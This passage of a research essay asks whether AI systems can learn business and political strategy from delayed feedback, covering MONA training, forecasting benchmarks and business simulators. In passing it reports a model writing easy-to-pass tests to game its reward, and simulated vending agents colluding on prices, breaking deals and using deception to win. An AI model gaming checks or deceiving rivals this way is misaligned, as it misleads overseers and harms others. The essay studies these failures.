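In 2025 Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a method that relies entirely on such judgment for anything beyond the present step. They call it MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it:

r_t + γr_{t+1} + γ²r_{t+2} + …

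MONA credits it only with the immediate reward and an overseer's approval of the action:

r_t + approval_t

The overseer tries to predict where the action will lead and approves it if the expected results are good. The actual outcome does not affect the action's score.

MONA is intended to improve safety, because a system that learns from distant results may discover a sequence of actions that scores highly in a way nobody wanted or would understand. In one of the DeepMind experiments, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program, and ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass. MONA removed that incentive because the program's later success did not add to the reward for writing the tests.

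As a side effect, MONA removes the delay completely. A system could learn to advise on coalitions from an overseer's opinion of each proposal, without any election results. But it learns the overseer's idea of a good strategy. If she doesn't see why a sacrifice works, the system will learn not to make it. Human overseers would probably have discouraged the most famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, since several professional commentators at first thought it was a mistake. AlphaGo had learned that such moves were good by playing games to the end.

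### Whether a system can surpass its judge

A system trained on someone's judgment can do better than that person, because people can often recognize a good plan that they would not have thought of. Suppose a panel's ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with how well plans turn out, and the panel picks its favourite from 1,000 plans written by a system. If quality and ratings are normally distributed, the favourite will on average be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the mean plan, and better than roughly 95% of the plans. If the panel's own plans are no better than the mean, a system that learns to write plans like the favourite will write much better plans than the panel does.

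A developer can also improve the judge. Averaging the opinions of many experts removes their individual errors, and an expert with a week, a research staff and a critic to point out a plan's flaws will see more than one with ten minutes. The judge could also wait for part of the outcome, since an expert who looks at a coalition after six months knows things that nobody knew when the parties signed.

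All of these gains, including those from selecting among the 1,000 plans, are limited to aspects of quality that the judge can perceive. If every expert on the panel believes that voters reward economic competence, when in fact they punish broken promises, a larger panel will only be more confident in the same mistake. Training on these judgments could plausibly bring a system up to the level of the best human strategists and somewhat beyond, by making it more consistent and by searching through more options than anyone has time for. But it can't supply strategic knowledge that no judge has, which the results of finished games did supply in Go.

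Existing evidence from business does not show even that much. In the debate that Chatterji and colleagues published, Csaszar cites a study in which experienced investors rated business plans written by a language model more favourably, on average, than plans that entrepreneurs had submitted to a leading start-up accelerator. The study shows which plans investors preferred, but nobody founded the companies, so it does not show which plans would have made money.

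### Tools for measuring strategy

Csaszar wants scholars to build three kinds of measuring tools. Benchmarks would test whether a system can predict results that weren't in its training data, such as how a product launch turned out or how the stock market reacted to a company's announcement. In comparative ratings, experts would score plans by AI systems and by people for novelty, feasibility and expected value. Capability assessments would test a system for what one would want to know about a new chief executive, including attitude to risk and the ability to reason about causes.

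All of these measures can be checked. A capability assessment is some way from the final outcome, since a person can reason well about causes and still run a company badly, and comparative ratings have the weaknesses of the people who give them. The benchmarks look strongest because they are scored against real results rather than a panel's judgment, though each is only as valid as the result it uses.

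Stock-market reactions are a good test, since they arrive within days and reflect the opinions of people with money at stake. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) collected 13,237 acquisitions by American public companies between 1976 and 2022. For each, they measured how far the buyer's share price moved over the three days around the announcement, beyond what general market movements would explain. They trained machine-learning models on the deals up to May 2012, using 286 facts about the companies, the deal and the economy, and used them to predict the reaction to 2,647 later deals.

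The best model explained 55% of the variation in the deals it had trained on and 4.1% in the later ones. It correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall in 57.8% of cases, which Qu and colleagues compare with the 50% that guessing would achieve. In their data, the price rose in 1,525 of the 2,647 deals, so a rule that always predicted a rise would have been right 57.6% of the time, or in five fewer deals than the model.

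The model's predictions contained some information. The buyer's share price rose after 60% of the deals for which the model predicted a rise and after 50% of the others. If managers had dropped every deal with a negative prediction, the total gain in the buyers' market value at announcement would have been $80.9 billion over the decade instead of $67.5 billion. So when deals are this large, a slightly informative prediction may be worth a lot of money, provided that the market's reaction to the announcement measures what a deal is worth.

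The stock market's first reaction to an acquisition announcement seems not to predict whether the deal will create value. In *The (Missing) Relation Between Acquisition Announcement Returns and Value Creation*, Ben-David summarizes a study he and three other finance professors did of more than 47,000 announcements between 1980 and 2018. They compared the market's first reaction with later outcomes, including whether the buyer had to write down the value of the purchase within five years and how its operating profits changed over three and six years. The later measures agreed with one another to a significant degree, but the market's reaction was not related to any of them in any period or type of deal the researchers tried.

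One of his examples suggests why. When Microsoft bought CyberX for $160 million, Microsoft's shares rose by 2.25%, adding $33.5 billion to its market value. Investors can't have thought that CyberX was worth 200 times its price. An announcement makes them reconsider the buyer as a whole, and the buyer is usually so much larger than the target that this hides any information about the deal. In dollars, the reaction varied 6 to 13 times as much with the buyer's size as with the deal's size.

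Qu and colleagues partly anticipate this objection, accepting that the reaction may reflect the market's mood more than long-term value. They recommend using predictions of it as one input among several, because investors may know things that managers don't. That is reasonable for a manager, who can weigh the prediction against everything else she knows, but it works poorly for training, because the system would be trained to optimize the reaction alone. Csaszar's first example of a benchmark for strategy therefore appears to be checkable but not valid.

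Ben-David and his colleagues also built a simple model from facts public on the day of the announcement, such as the relative size of the deal, the method of payment and the buyer's debts, and fitted it to the later results instead of the share price. It predicted those results reasonably well, including for deals not used to fit it. Over five years, shares of the buyers with the best predicted results did 8% to 11% better than shares of those with the worst, while sorting the deals by the market's reaction gave a difference of less than 3%.

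This early signal about a real strategic decision is available because thousands of past acquisitions have known outcomes. P3 is too strong for decisions that companies make that often. The model still shows only which deals tended to go well, without explaining why. If companies that could afford to pay cash were better managed to begin with, a weak company would gain nothing by switching to cash.

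### When the signal becomes the target

That problem is worse in training than in ordinary use, because training searches for whatever raises the score. Under Goodhart's law, as usually stated, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Csaszar, Lee and their co-authors call the law a central challenge in automating strategic tasks.

In the mildest form of the law, a high score overstates the quality behind it. If each plan's score is the sum of its true quality and an independent error, both following bell curves with the same spread, then the best-scoring plan of 1,000 will on average owe half its lead to quality and half to error. That plan is still much better than average, and pushing harder for a high score continues to raise true quality.

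Loopholes are a more serious problem. Suppose one plan in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the scoring and gets a very high score for doing something useless. A manager who compares ten plans has about a 1% chance of seeing one, so she can rely on the score for years. A training run that tries 10,000 plans is almost certain to find one, and reinforcement learning will then make similar plans more common. A measure that has long worked well for human decision-makers can therefore fail in its first week as a reward. If market reactions were the reward, for example, a system might learn to have very large companies announce small purchases on days when they have other good news.

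Developers can close a loophole when they find it, and they can stop training before the score and the real outcome diverge. Both remedies require new data on real outcomes, because the score keeps rising even after the two diverge. In programming, someone can run the software and see within minutes that it passes the tests without doing what it was meant to do. A company that trained a system on predicted success in acquisitions would need years of profits and write-downs from the deals the system recommended to learn whether the predictions were still accurate. By then, the company would have made many more deals on the system's advice.

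## Forecasts: a part of strategy that can be scored

A party leader deciding whether to join a coalition needs to know how long the government is likely to last and whether the economy will be growing at the next election. Nobody can score her decision for years, but she can check her advisers' forecasts as events unfold, and a developer can check an AI system's forecasts in the same way. Forecasting is therefore an obvious place to look for an exception to premise P3, which says that no early signal is a good enough proxy for strategic outcomes.

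### Scoring a probability

A common measure of a forecast is the Brier score,

(p − y)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave, and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. An adviser who gives the government a 70% chance of lasting the year scores 0.09 if it lasts and 0.49 if it falls. Saying 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The score rewards honesty. If the adviser believes her 70%, she expects to score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. She would expect 0.30 if she claimed certainty and 0.25 if she hedged by saying 50%. In general, when the true chance of an event is q, a forecast of p scores on average

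(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. The plain distance between p and y lacks it. Under that measure the adviser would expect 0.42 for an honest 70% and 0.30 for a false 100%, so a system trained on it would learn to exaggerate.

Forecasting avoids much of the difficulty of learning from strategic outcomes. A party may face one coalition decision in four years, but in that time its advisers can make forecasts on hundreds of questions about the government, many of which resolve within weeks. A forecast also usually has no effect on the event, so one outcome is enough to score every possible forecast. For the same reason, a developer can reuse old questions by giving a model only the information available last March and scoring its forecasts against what happened in April.

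Luck still affects scores through the second term of the formula. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions about events that each have a 50% chance of happening. One always gives the true probability and the other is always 10 percentage points off. The first scores better by an average of 0.01 per question, but luck makes that difference vary with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it takes about 785 questions to tell them apart. Questions arrive much faster than elections, though. Metaculus, a forecasting website, scored 297 questions in a single tournament in early 2026, and at that rate 785 would take less than a year.

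### Training on resolved questions

Researchers began training language models on such questions in earnest in 2025. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) describes models trained on 9,800 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on events, and tested on 2,300 more. The training questions resolved between July and mid-December 2024, and the test questions resolved in the following weeks. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training one of the same models, with 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning. The reward was the negative Brier score. In one version, a missing or garbled forecast received a reward of −0.25, the same as a forecast of 50%, because a harsher penalty might have made the training collapse.

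According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained on a proper score matched the reported accuracy of larger frontier models and was better calibrated. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events given a 70% chance happen. This is a real gain, but adjusting a model's finished forecasts with a simple formula can also improve calibration. The survey recommends comparing the two approaches on the same data and computing budget to show how much foresight the training adds.

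When a model must name the outcome itself, such as the next finance minister, and say how confident it is, the Brier score gives it little incentive to find better answers to hard questions. Its confidence on such questions should be low, and the score then hardly depends on whether the name is right. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) reports that adding a point for a correct answer led to higher accuracy than using the Brier score alone, without making the Brier score worse. With this reward the model answered "Unknown" only about 4% of the time. The extra point doesn't encourage false confidence, because it depends on the answer and not on the stated probability.

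More recent experiments let the model do its own research. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), an agent searches for information available before a cutoff date and then gives a probability. The researchers trained it on 2,113 Polymarket questions with market prices between 10% and 90% and cutoffs 7 to 90 days before the outcome. They hid the price from the agent because copying it would have been an easy way to score well. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of replayable forecasting environments, also hides the price but uses it in scoring. One of its measures is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what happened, minus the logarithm of the market's probability, so an agent that only reproduced the market's probability would score zero.

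These datasets are small compared with those in mathematics, and extra attempts help less. When a model tries a mathematics problem 16 times, some attempts can be right and others wrong, but 16 forecasts on one question are all scored against the same outcome. If an event with a 10% chance happens, training favours the attempts that gave it the highest probability, although those were the worst estimates. Only training on other questions can correct this. The outcomes of 9,800 yes-or-no questions contain at most 9,800 bits of information, or about 1.2 kilobytes, however many attempts the model makes. That may well be enough to fix a general habit such as overconfidence, but it seems unlikely to teach a model much about how coalitions break up unless the model already knows most of it from reading.

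### Leaked answers

Testing a model on a past question is fair only if the model has no access to the answer. The outcome may be in its training data, or its search tool may find a page updated after the event. Even a small leak can make a model look more skilled than it is. Suppose a model's forecasts score 0.20 on average without leaks, but the answers to a tenth of the questions have leaked and it scores zero on those. Its average falls to 0.18. A forecaster whose probabilities were 14 percentage points off on every question would have to eliminate that error completely to improve as much.

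Leaks do more harm in training than in testing. Training rewards the attempts in which the model remembered or found the answer, so the model gets better at finding leaks and learns less about forecasting.

Developers can protect themselves by using recent questions. In *Do Your Own Research*, every outcome came after the release of the model being trained, and the test questions resolved after all the training questions. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) used a language model to write questions from about 800 news and data sources, with outcomes due three to seven days later. Its reinforcement learning used 680 questions from these sources and prediction markets, all written before training and resolved afterwards. Training finished on 25 August 2026, and the test used markets that opened from 31 August.

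Such precautions bring back part of the calendar delay. Three months after a model's training text ends, only three months of clean outcomes exist, and none for questions that take a year to resolve. A system could practise five-year forecasts on real events only if it knew nothing about the last five years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, describes removing all knowledge of modern events from an AI as the dream set-up for testing long-range forecasts. A developer could come close by training a model from scratch on older text only, but would have to build a whole model for the purpose.

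### Contradictions as an early signal

Some bad forecasts give themselves away before anything happens. Suppose a system gives the coalition a 40% chance of collapsing within one year and a 30% chance of collapsing within two. Both cannot be right, since a government that collapses within one year has also collapsed within two. Changing both forecasts to 35% would improve the combined Brier score whatever happened:

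| What happens | Original forecasts | Both at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse in the first year | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| Collapse in the second year | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| No collapse | 0.250 | 0.245 |

A program can check an AI system's forecasts for consistency on thousands of questions in minutes, including questions about 2050. It can test whether the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, or whether the system's answer changes when the question is reworded. Consistency is therefore one of the few immediate signals about distant forecasts.

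Consistency is also a weak test, because a forecaster can be consistent and wrong. A system that gave every government a 1% chance of ever collapsing would pass the test above, and training that rewarded only consistency might produce such a system. Consistency checks are most useful alongside real outcomes, for finding errors on questions whose answers are still years away. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, concedes that AI agents still sometimes fail to apply probability correctly.

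### Thirty live ventures

Most forecasting questions are about public events, so skill at them might not carry over to business strategy. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) tested models on a task closer to an investor's work. They chose 30 American technology projects that were raising money on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, and asked which would raise the most. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended, and the researchers registered the predictions publicly while the fundraising was still under way, so the models could not have seen the results.

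Twenty language models read anonymous 500-word summaries of 30 projects and picked the likely winner from every pair. Each model saw every pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the project that came first, and so made 870 comparisons. The researchers divided the same 870 comparisons among 346 managers. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper, without AI, while being filmed.

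The measure was rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order is exactly right and about 0 when someone guesses. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.74 and put 79% of pairs in the right order. The three investors ranged from 0.04 to 0.45, and the best of them ordered 67% of pairs correctly. The managers' combined ranking scored 0.19, which could be due to chance.

Thirty projects are too few for firm conclusions. The difference between the best model and the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The best model was also picked from 20 and the best investor from only three, so luck is more likely to have raised the model's score. But several models scored above 0.60, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole result. Csaszar and his co-authors repeated the test on 26 other projects, with models only. Scores were somewhat lower, and the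 models that had done well the first time tended to do well again.

The humans' results look different on another measure. An investor can't back every project, so the researchers also calculated how much money each forecaster's top five picks had raised, as a share of what the true top five raised. The managers got 85%, about as much as the leading models, while the investor with the best overall ranking got 50%. One project had raised over a third of all the money, so this result depends heavily on which forecasters included it in their five. It also shows that a forecaster can rank ordinary projects poorly and still pick the one that matters most.

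The tournament's main limitation is its choice of questions. The outcomes were known within weeks, before any competitor had time to react. Raising money is also only the beginning for a venture, as Csaszar and colleagues acknowledge. The result is still relevant to premise P4, that no other source supplies strategic skill, because these were general-purpose models that nobody had trained on Kickstarter results for the test. Models that did better on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions, tended to forecast better, while scores on a programming benchmark had no clear relation to forecasting. This is weak evidence that skill at difficult, checkable questions transfers to business forecasts, since the analysis included only 19 models.

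### AI systems against the best forecasters

In the second quarter of 2025, a team of professional forecasters recruited by Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI bots by an average of 20 points per question. The professionals' lead was 1.25 points on 99 questions in spring 2026 and 0.26 points in the summer tournament (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). Neither 2026 lead was statistically significant. The teams may still have differed, since the spring result was compatible with anything from a human lead of nearly 5 points to an AI lead of more than 2, but a gap as large as the one in 2025 can be ruled out. Individual professionals did better than the team scores suggest, with nine of the ten beating every bot in the spring and four doing so in the summer.

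On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, hundreds of entrants competed on questions about topics such as the price of oil, which resolved within about four months. One man in Texas built the winning system, spending less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The cup's human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, according to the same article.

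The third piece of evidence is more disputed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. But the superforecasters' predictions dated from 2024, so comparing them with today's systems required a statistical extrapolation that the institute itself says grows less reliable over time. This is the main objection in *Not So Fast*, published by Good Judgment, which has an interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions. The objection is nevertheless sound. In *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company adds that the questions resolved so far are mostly those with the shortest horizons.

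Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, points out that some of the benchmark's questions give forecasters the current market price, and anyone who copies it will be as accurate as the market. None of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark reliably beat the price. The superforecasters didn't either, so the result doesn't show that people forecast better than AI. But equal scores on these questions are weak evidence of how well people or AI would forecast something no market had priced, which is the usual situation in strategy.

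On balance, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on public questions that resolve within a few months. Training on outcomes probably explains only part of this. The Hindustan Times article attributes much of the improvement to the general growth of language models. Forecasting companies also add software that gathers news, divides a question into parts and combines several models' answers, and they can test instructions on past questions to see which work best. Such software seems to improve accuracy. Metaculus reports in *AI forecasting in 2026* that a bot built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a simple prompt and a news search ranked only 33rd of the 54 most active entrants in its spring 2026 cup, while Preseen's system came third.

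P4 looks weak for forecasting, since most of the skill came from somewhere other than scored forecasts. Amodei's argument about generalization would suggest that it came from practice at mathematics and code, but it could also have come from training on a vast number of accounts of how past wars, elections and product launches turned out.

### How much of the future is predictable

We can infer little about ten-year forecasts from parity over four months. Barak and Edelman argue that extra intelligence is worth less as the horizon lengthens, because a world full of people reacting to one another behaves chaotically. They compare this to weather forecasting, where a supercomputer easily beats a rule of thumb for the next few days, but neither is much use for a particular day next month. If they are right, a brilliant strategist will predict the distant future about as badly as a competent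 one.

They support this with a study by Dal Bó and colleagues of the scores that Swedish men achieved on army entrance tests.

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 |
| Mayors | 0.6 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 |
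| Medical doctors | 1.2 |

Leaders score above average but below doctors. Barak and Edelman reason that if quick information processing were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. But no occupation in the table comes close to that, not even medicine, where they believe such skill matters more. The scores also reflect who gets a job rather than who does it well. Medical schools select students partly by examination, while voters and party members may care more about charm or loyalty. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, the opposite of what one would expect if intelligence mattered less for bigger decisions. Barak and Edelman reply in a footnote that companies pay chief executives so much that they would surely hire cleverer ones if it helped. That assumes boards can tell who would do better,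 which is doubtful because they have so few results to judge by.

Forecasting records are a more direct test. According to Hindustan Times, Barbara Mellers and colleagues found in 2015 that superforecasters could distinguish events that would happen from those that wouldn't as reliably 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters could 60 days ahead. This fivefold difference fits the view that events become gradually harder to predict the further away they are, and that better forecasters can predict further ahead.

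There is little evidence on how accurate forecasts are beyond a year or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared superforecasters with specialists on 38 questions they had answered in 2022 and whose outcomes were known by mid-2025. The two groups did equally well overall. Either general forecasting skill made up for a lack of specialist knowledge, or neither helped much over that period, and we cannot tell which from the equal results alone. For longer periods, Astral Codex Ten calls a study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot", but notes that it is evidence only about people, not AI.

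Another approach is to measure how far anyone has beaten a simple rule. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study, co-authored by Daniel Reeves, in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Reeves takes this as a sign that the models were already near the limit. The post replies that leagues deliberately keep matches hard to predict, for example with salary caps, and that the market's small advantage was still half as large as the gain from knowing how good the two teams were. It gives 70–30 odds that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters.

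Poor predictability and poor feedback are easy to confuse, because both leave a system with mediocre forecasts. Suppose 20% of governments fall in a given period. Always saying 20% gives a Brier score of 0.16. Over one year, a perfect analyst might sort governments into a safe 80% with a 10% risk and a shaky 20% with a 60% risk, which would improve her score to 0.12. About 180 outcomes would be enough to show that she had learned to tell the two groups apart. Over a longer period in which the same share of governments fall, early signs might only let her separate an 18% risk from a 28% risk. Her score would then be 0.158, hardly better than always saying 20%, and it would take about 3,800 outcomes to detect the difference.

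In the second case more training would achieve little, because the rule is already close to the best forecast possible. AI would remain worse at long-range prediction than at algebra, but so would every human, and a rival with better feedback would gain almost nothing. The argument that strategic judgment can't be trained requires that there be knowledge that would help a system but that its feedback can't supply. The better test is therefore whether some forecasters do reliably well at a given range while training on outcomes fails to produce others like them. The AI results count against the argument at a range of months, but at a range of decades there are too few results to tell whether there is much to learn.

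Unpredictability also matters less to a strategist who can change course. A government that reviews its plans every month can rely mostly on forecasts for the next few months. Long-range forecasts are essential mainly for choices that are hard to reverse, such as building a nuclear power station.

### From forecasts to choices

Deciding what to do takes more than predicting what will happen. The party leader has to compare the future in which she joins the coalition with the one in which she doesn't, and she will see only one of them. Suppose an adviser gives the party a 55% chance of keeping its seats if it joins and a 30% chance if it stays out. Once she joins, the 55% forecast can be scored after the next election, but the 30% forecast never can. If the true chance outside government was 70%, the advice was badly wrong, but the adviser's record doesn't suffer. An adviser who wanted the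 party in government could even understate its chances outside on purpose, because a proper scoring rule encourages honesty only about forecasts that are eventually checked.

A conditional forecast predicts what will happen if some other event does. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested the AI systems of late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary questions. Experts whom the blog consulted a year later expected gradual improvement and thought that AI was still behind top superforecasters. Even an accurate conditional forecast describes only an association, the lowest level of the causal ladder, while the leader's question is about the effect of an action. One company tries to estimate that effect by having its system forecast many combinations of circumstances and compare cases that differ only in the decision, but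 no study has shown how well this works.

A system can also forecast well and then act badly on its forecasts, a problem that forecasting scores cannot detect. Stair AI (2026), a company that sells tools for auditing AI agents, had 56 AI agents bet on football's World Cup. It says that 68% of them would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own stated probabilities, which suggests that many had usable forecasts but poor rules for using them. In 24% of bets, an agent went against the outcome its own reasoning most supported. That need not be a mistake, since backing an unlikely winner is sensible when the odds are generous enough. These figures come from a press release and cover one tournament.

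Betting agents are given their options, but the party leader's best plan might be one that nobody has proposed, such as supporting the government from outside in return for a new voting system. Her forecasters will not assess it until somebody thinks of it. She also cannot try a plan and then undo it. For that reason, the Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilizations, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

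## Practice in simulated worlds

A computer game such as Freeciv or Dota 2 is a simulator, a program that computes the consequences of each choice. With a simulator of coalition politics, the party leader could join the government, play out four years in a minute, then return to the night of the talks and stay out of the government instead. No private poll or hidden crisis would confound the comparison, because the developer would decide which option to try.

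A developer can also give both choices the same luck, so that the same recession arrives in the same month whether or not the party joined. The number of runs needed for each choice is then about

n ≈ 7.85 × 2σ²(1 − ρ) / δ²

where δ and σ are again the true difference and the spread of results, and ρ is the correlation between their results when they face the same events. If results vary by 20 points and the true difference is 2, separate runs would require about 1,570 for each choice. With shared luck and a correlation of 0.9, 157 are enough.

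A simulator therefore deals with delay, scarcity and confounding at once. If it were accurate, premise P3 would be false for every decision it covered, because a good early signal would be available on demand. Its usefulness depends on whether lessons learned in it also hold in the real world.

### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves simultaneously. The game has no dice and promises aren't binding, so the only uncertainty is what the other players will do. A program can reproduce the rules perfectly, but a simulated game also needs players.

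In 2021 researchers at Meta trained a system to play Diplomacy without messages, entirely through games against copies of itself. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* reports that it became better than any human at a two-player variant. In the seven-player game, however, the style it had learned from playing itself was incompatible with that of systems that had learned from human games.

Meta described its next system, Cicero, in *Science* in 2022. Meta trained Cicero's language model on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 online games. Cicero also practised against itself, but the training penalized it for straying too far from the way people play. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, Cicero averaged more than double its opponents' score and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played more than once.

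Later work has made this achievement look narrower. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) describes about two dozen further games in which Cicero consistently outplayed people, mostly through tactics, but was limited at persuasion and deception. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) showed that ordinary language models could play the full game, including messages, without special training, though this doesn't mean they can beat experts.

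Cicero's simulated practice carried over to real opponents because data from tens of thousands of human games of Diplomacy kept it realistic. There is much less data for simulating coalition talks, since postwar Europe has produced only hundreds of coalition governments and most of the bargaining took place in private.

### Eight years at a battery company

Business schools have long used simulations to teach strategy. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) had 34 language models play one of them, Back Bay Battery. The player manages a fictional company for eight years. At the start, about 80% of revenue comes from an established type of battery and the rest from a new technology, the supercapacitor. Each year the player forecasts sales, sets prices and divides a research budget capped at 3% of forecast revenue.

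Around the fourth year, foreign competition cuts sales of the old battery, and good management can only limit the loss. Supercapacitors take off only after several years of concentrated research, which reduces profits in the meantime and may fail. The company fires a manager who misses a sales forecast by half or loses money three years in a row. The game therefore has costly commitments that are hard to reverse and feedback that is late and hard to interpret.

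Because teaching materials for the simulation are public, Allen and McDonald renamed everything in it. The supercapacitor, for instance, became the "Quantum Storage Cell". When they asked six models about the simulation by its real name, four described it in detail, but none could give useful advice about the renamed version. The score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue and final-year revenue from the new technology. For comparison, they used the first attempts of 249 MBA students.

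Scores improved greatly between the 2022 and early 2025 models. GPT-3.5 did far worse than the students, while o3-mini, o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat the students' average. But several of the most advanced models of 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3, fell below it. GPT-5 and others like it earned good profits from the old battery but neglected the new one. GPT-5 explained one such decision by writing, "Pause all QSC R&D due to long lead times". Allen and McDonald see this as a surprising weakness in managing uncertainty, and suggest that tuning models for tests in other fields may have caused it.

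"Decline" is only a rough description of the pattern. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day in April 2025, but o3 scored below the students' average and the lighter o4-mini scored above it. Scores seem to differ between the largest reasoning models and lighter ones at least as much as between new models and old ones.

The models also didn't know how they would be scored. The instructions only asked for strategic decisions, so a model that took profit to be the goal would do badly on the other two measures. Allen and McDonald partly tested this explanation by telling the models to focus on the emerging technology. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did only slightly better, while o3-mini spent so much on the new technology that it was soon fired. Misunderstanding the goal therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole result, though giving the models the scoring formula would have been a cleaner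 test.

More importantly for training, the simulation is deterministic, so the same decisions always produce the same results over its eight years. A player is uncertain only because she doesn't know its fixed rules. Csaszar and colleagues point out that such simulations test performance against known payoffs, not foresight about genuinely uncertain outcomes. Allen and McDonald deliberately tested only first encounters. A system that could replay the game thousands of times would memorize the best plan.

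That plan reflects the theory of Clayton Christensen, one of the simulation's designers, who argued that successful companies often fail because they neglect a new technology that is at first worse than their own. The simulation is programmed so that his theory holds, but in the actual market supercapacitors have remained a small business compared with batteries, so a manager who refused to fund them might have done rather well. A system trained on this simulation would learn to invest early in the new technology, and whether that is good judgment depends on how often his theory holds in real markets.

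### A year of running a shop

Other simulators test whether an AI agent can keep a business going over thousands of steps. *Vending-Bench* (2025) put language models in charge of a simulated vending machine. Each task was simple, but performance often deteriorated over long runs. Its successor lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the final bank balance, averaged over five runs. Andon Labs, which created the test, estimates that a strong human strategy would make roughly $63,000, and even the top models earn a small fraction of that, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

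Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed and could email one another under pseudonyms. They soon began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and then sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. These rivals respond to each other, unlike the competitors in the battery game, which appear only as news items and falling prices.

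The contest also shows how a simulator can train the wrong behaviour by omitting real-world penalties. Price-fixing is illegal in most countries, but a simulation that has no regulator and counts only money does not penalise it. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that three earlier Claude models had used deception and sought power to win. It found no such behaviour in Opus 4.8, which also took part in fewer price cartels and scored worse. If a developer had used the bank balance as a reward, training would have favoured the earlier models' behaviour.

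*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator with more realistic data. An agent starts with ¥100,000 and runs up to four online stores for a year. The 6,886 products and 576 suppliers it can choose from are based on records from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall. The agent never sees the suppliers' true costs or the exact demand, and about a quarter of the suppliers turn out to be fraudulent. Looking something up and acting both take simulated time, and a message to suppliers uses 30 minutes of a ten-hour day.

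Fan and colleagues ran 18 models five times each. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, turning its ¥100,000 into about ¥1.43 million on average, although it ranked 16th at avoiding fraud. Four models went bankrupt in some runs. The team also examined 8,647 repeat purchases of the same item from the same honest supplier to see whether the agents got better at bargaining during the year. Sixteen models showed no clear improvement. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview, a model from the team's employer, Alibaba, improved the most.

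So most of these agents learned little about bargaining within the year, even with a notebook for recording past prices. A developer might still be able to train them to bargain, since training would change the model itself over many simulated years. But this would be expensive, because a single run can last 4,000 turns, and a simulated year of work by a language model takes far more computing than a mathematics problem does.

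Experiments with real shops have begun to test whether results from simulation carry over. Anthropic describes its experiment, in which Claude ran a small shop, as the logical next step after the simulated one. By the time of Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven real machines in the offices of AI companies and similar businesses, and agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. Futurism reports that an agent running a kiosk at a newspaper began with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Just over six months after that experiment, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, outperformed its competitors in the simulation.

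The simulator and the real shops used different models at different times, so the contrast in results doesn't show that simulated success fails to carry over to real shops. A fair test would run the same models in both settings and check whether they rank in the same order.

### Who plays the other side

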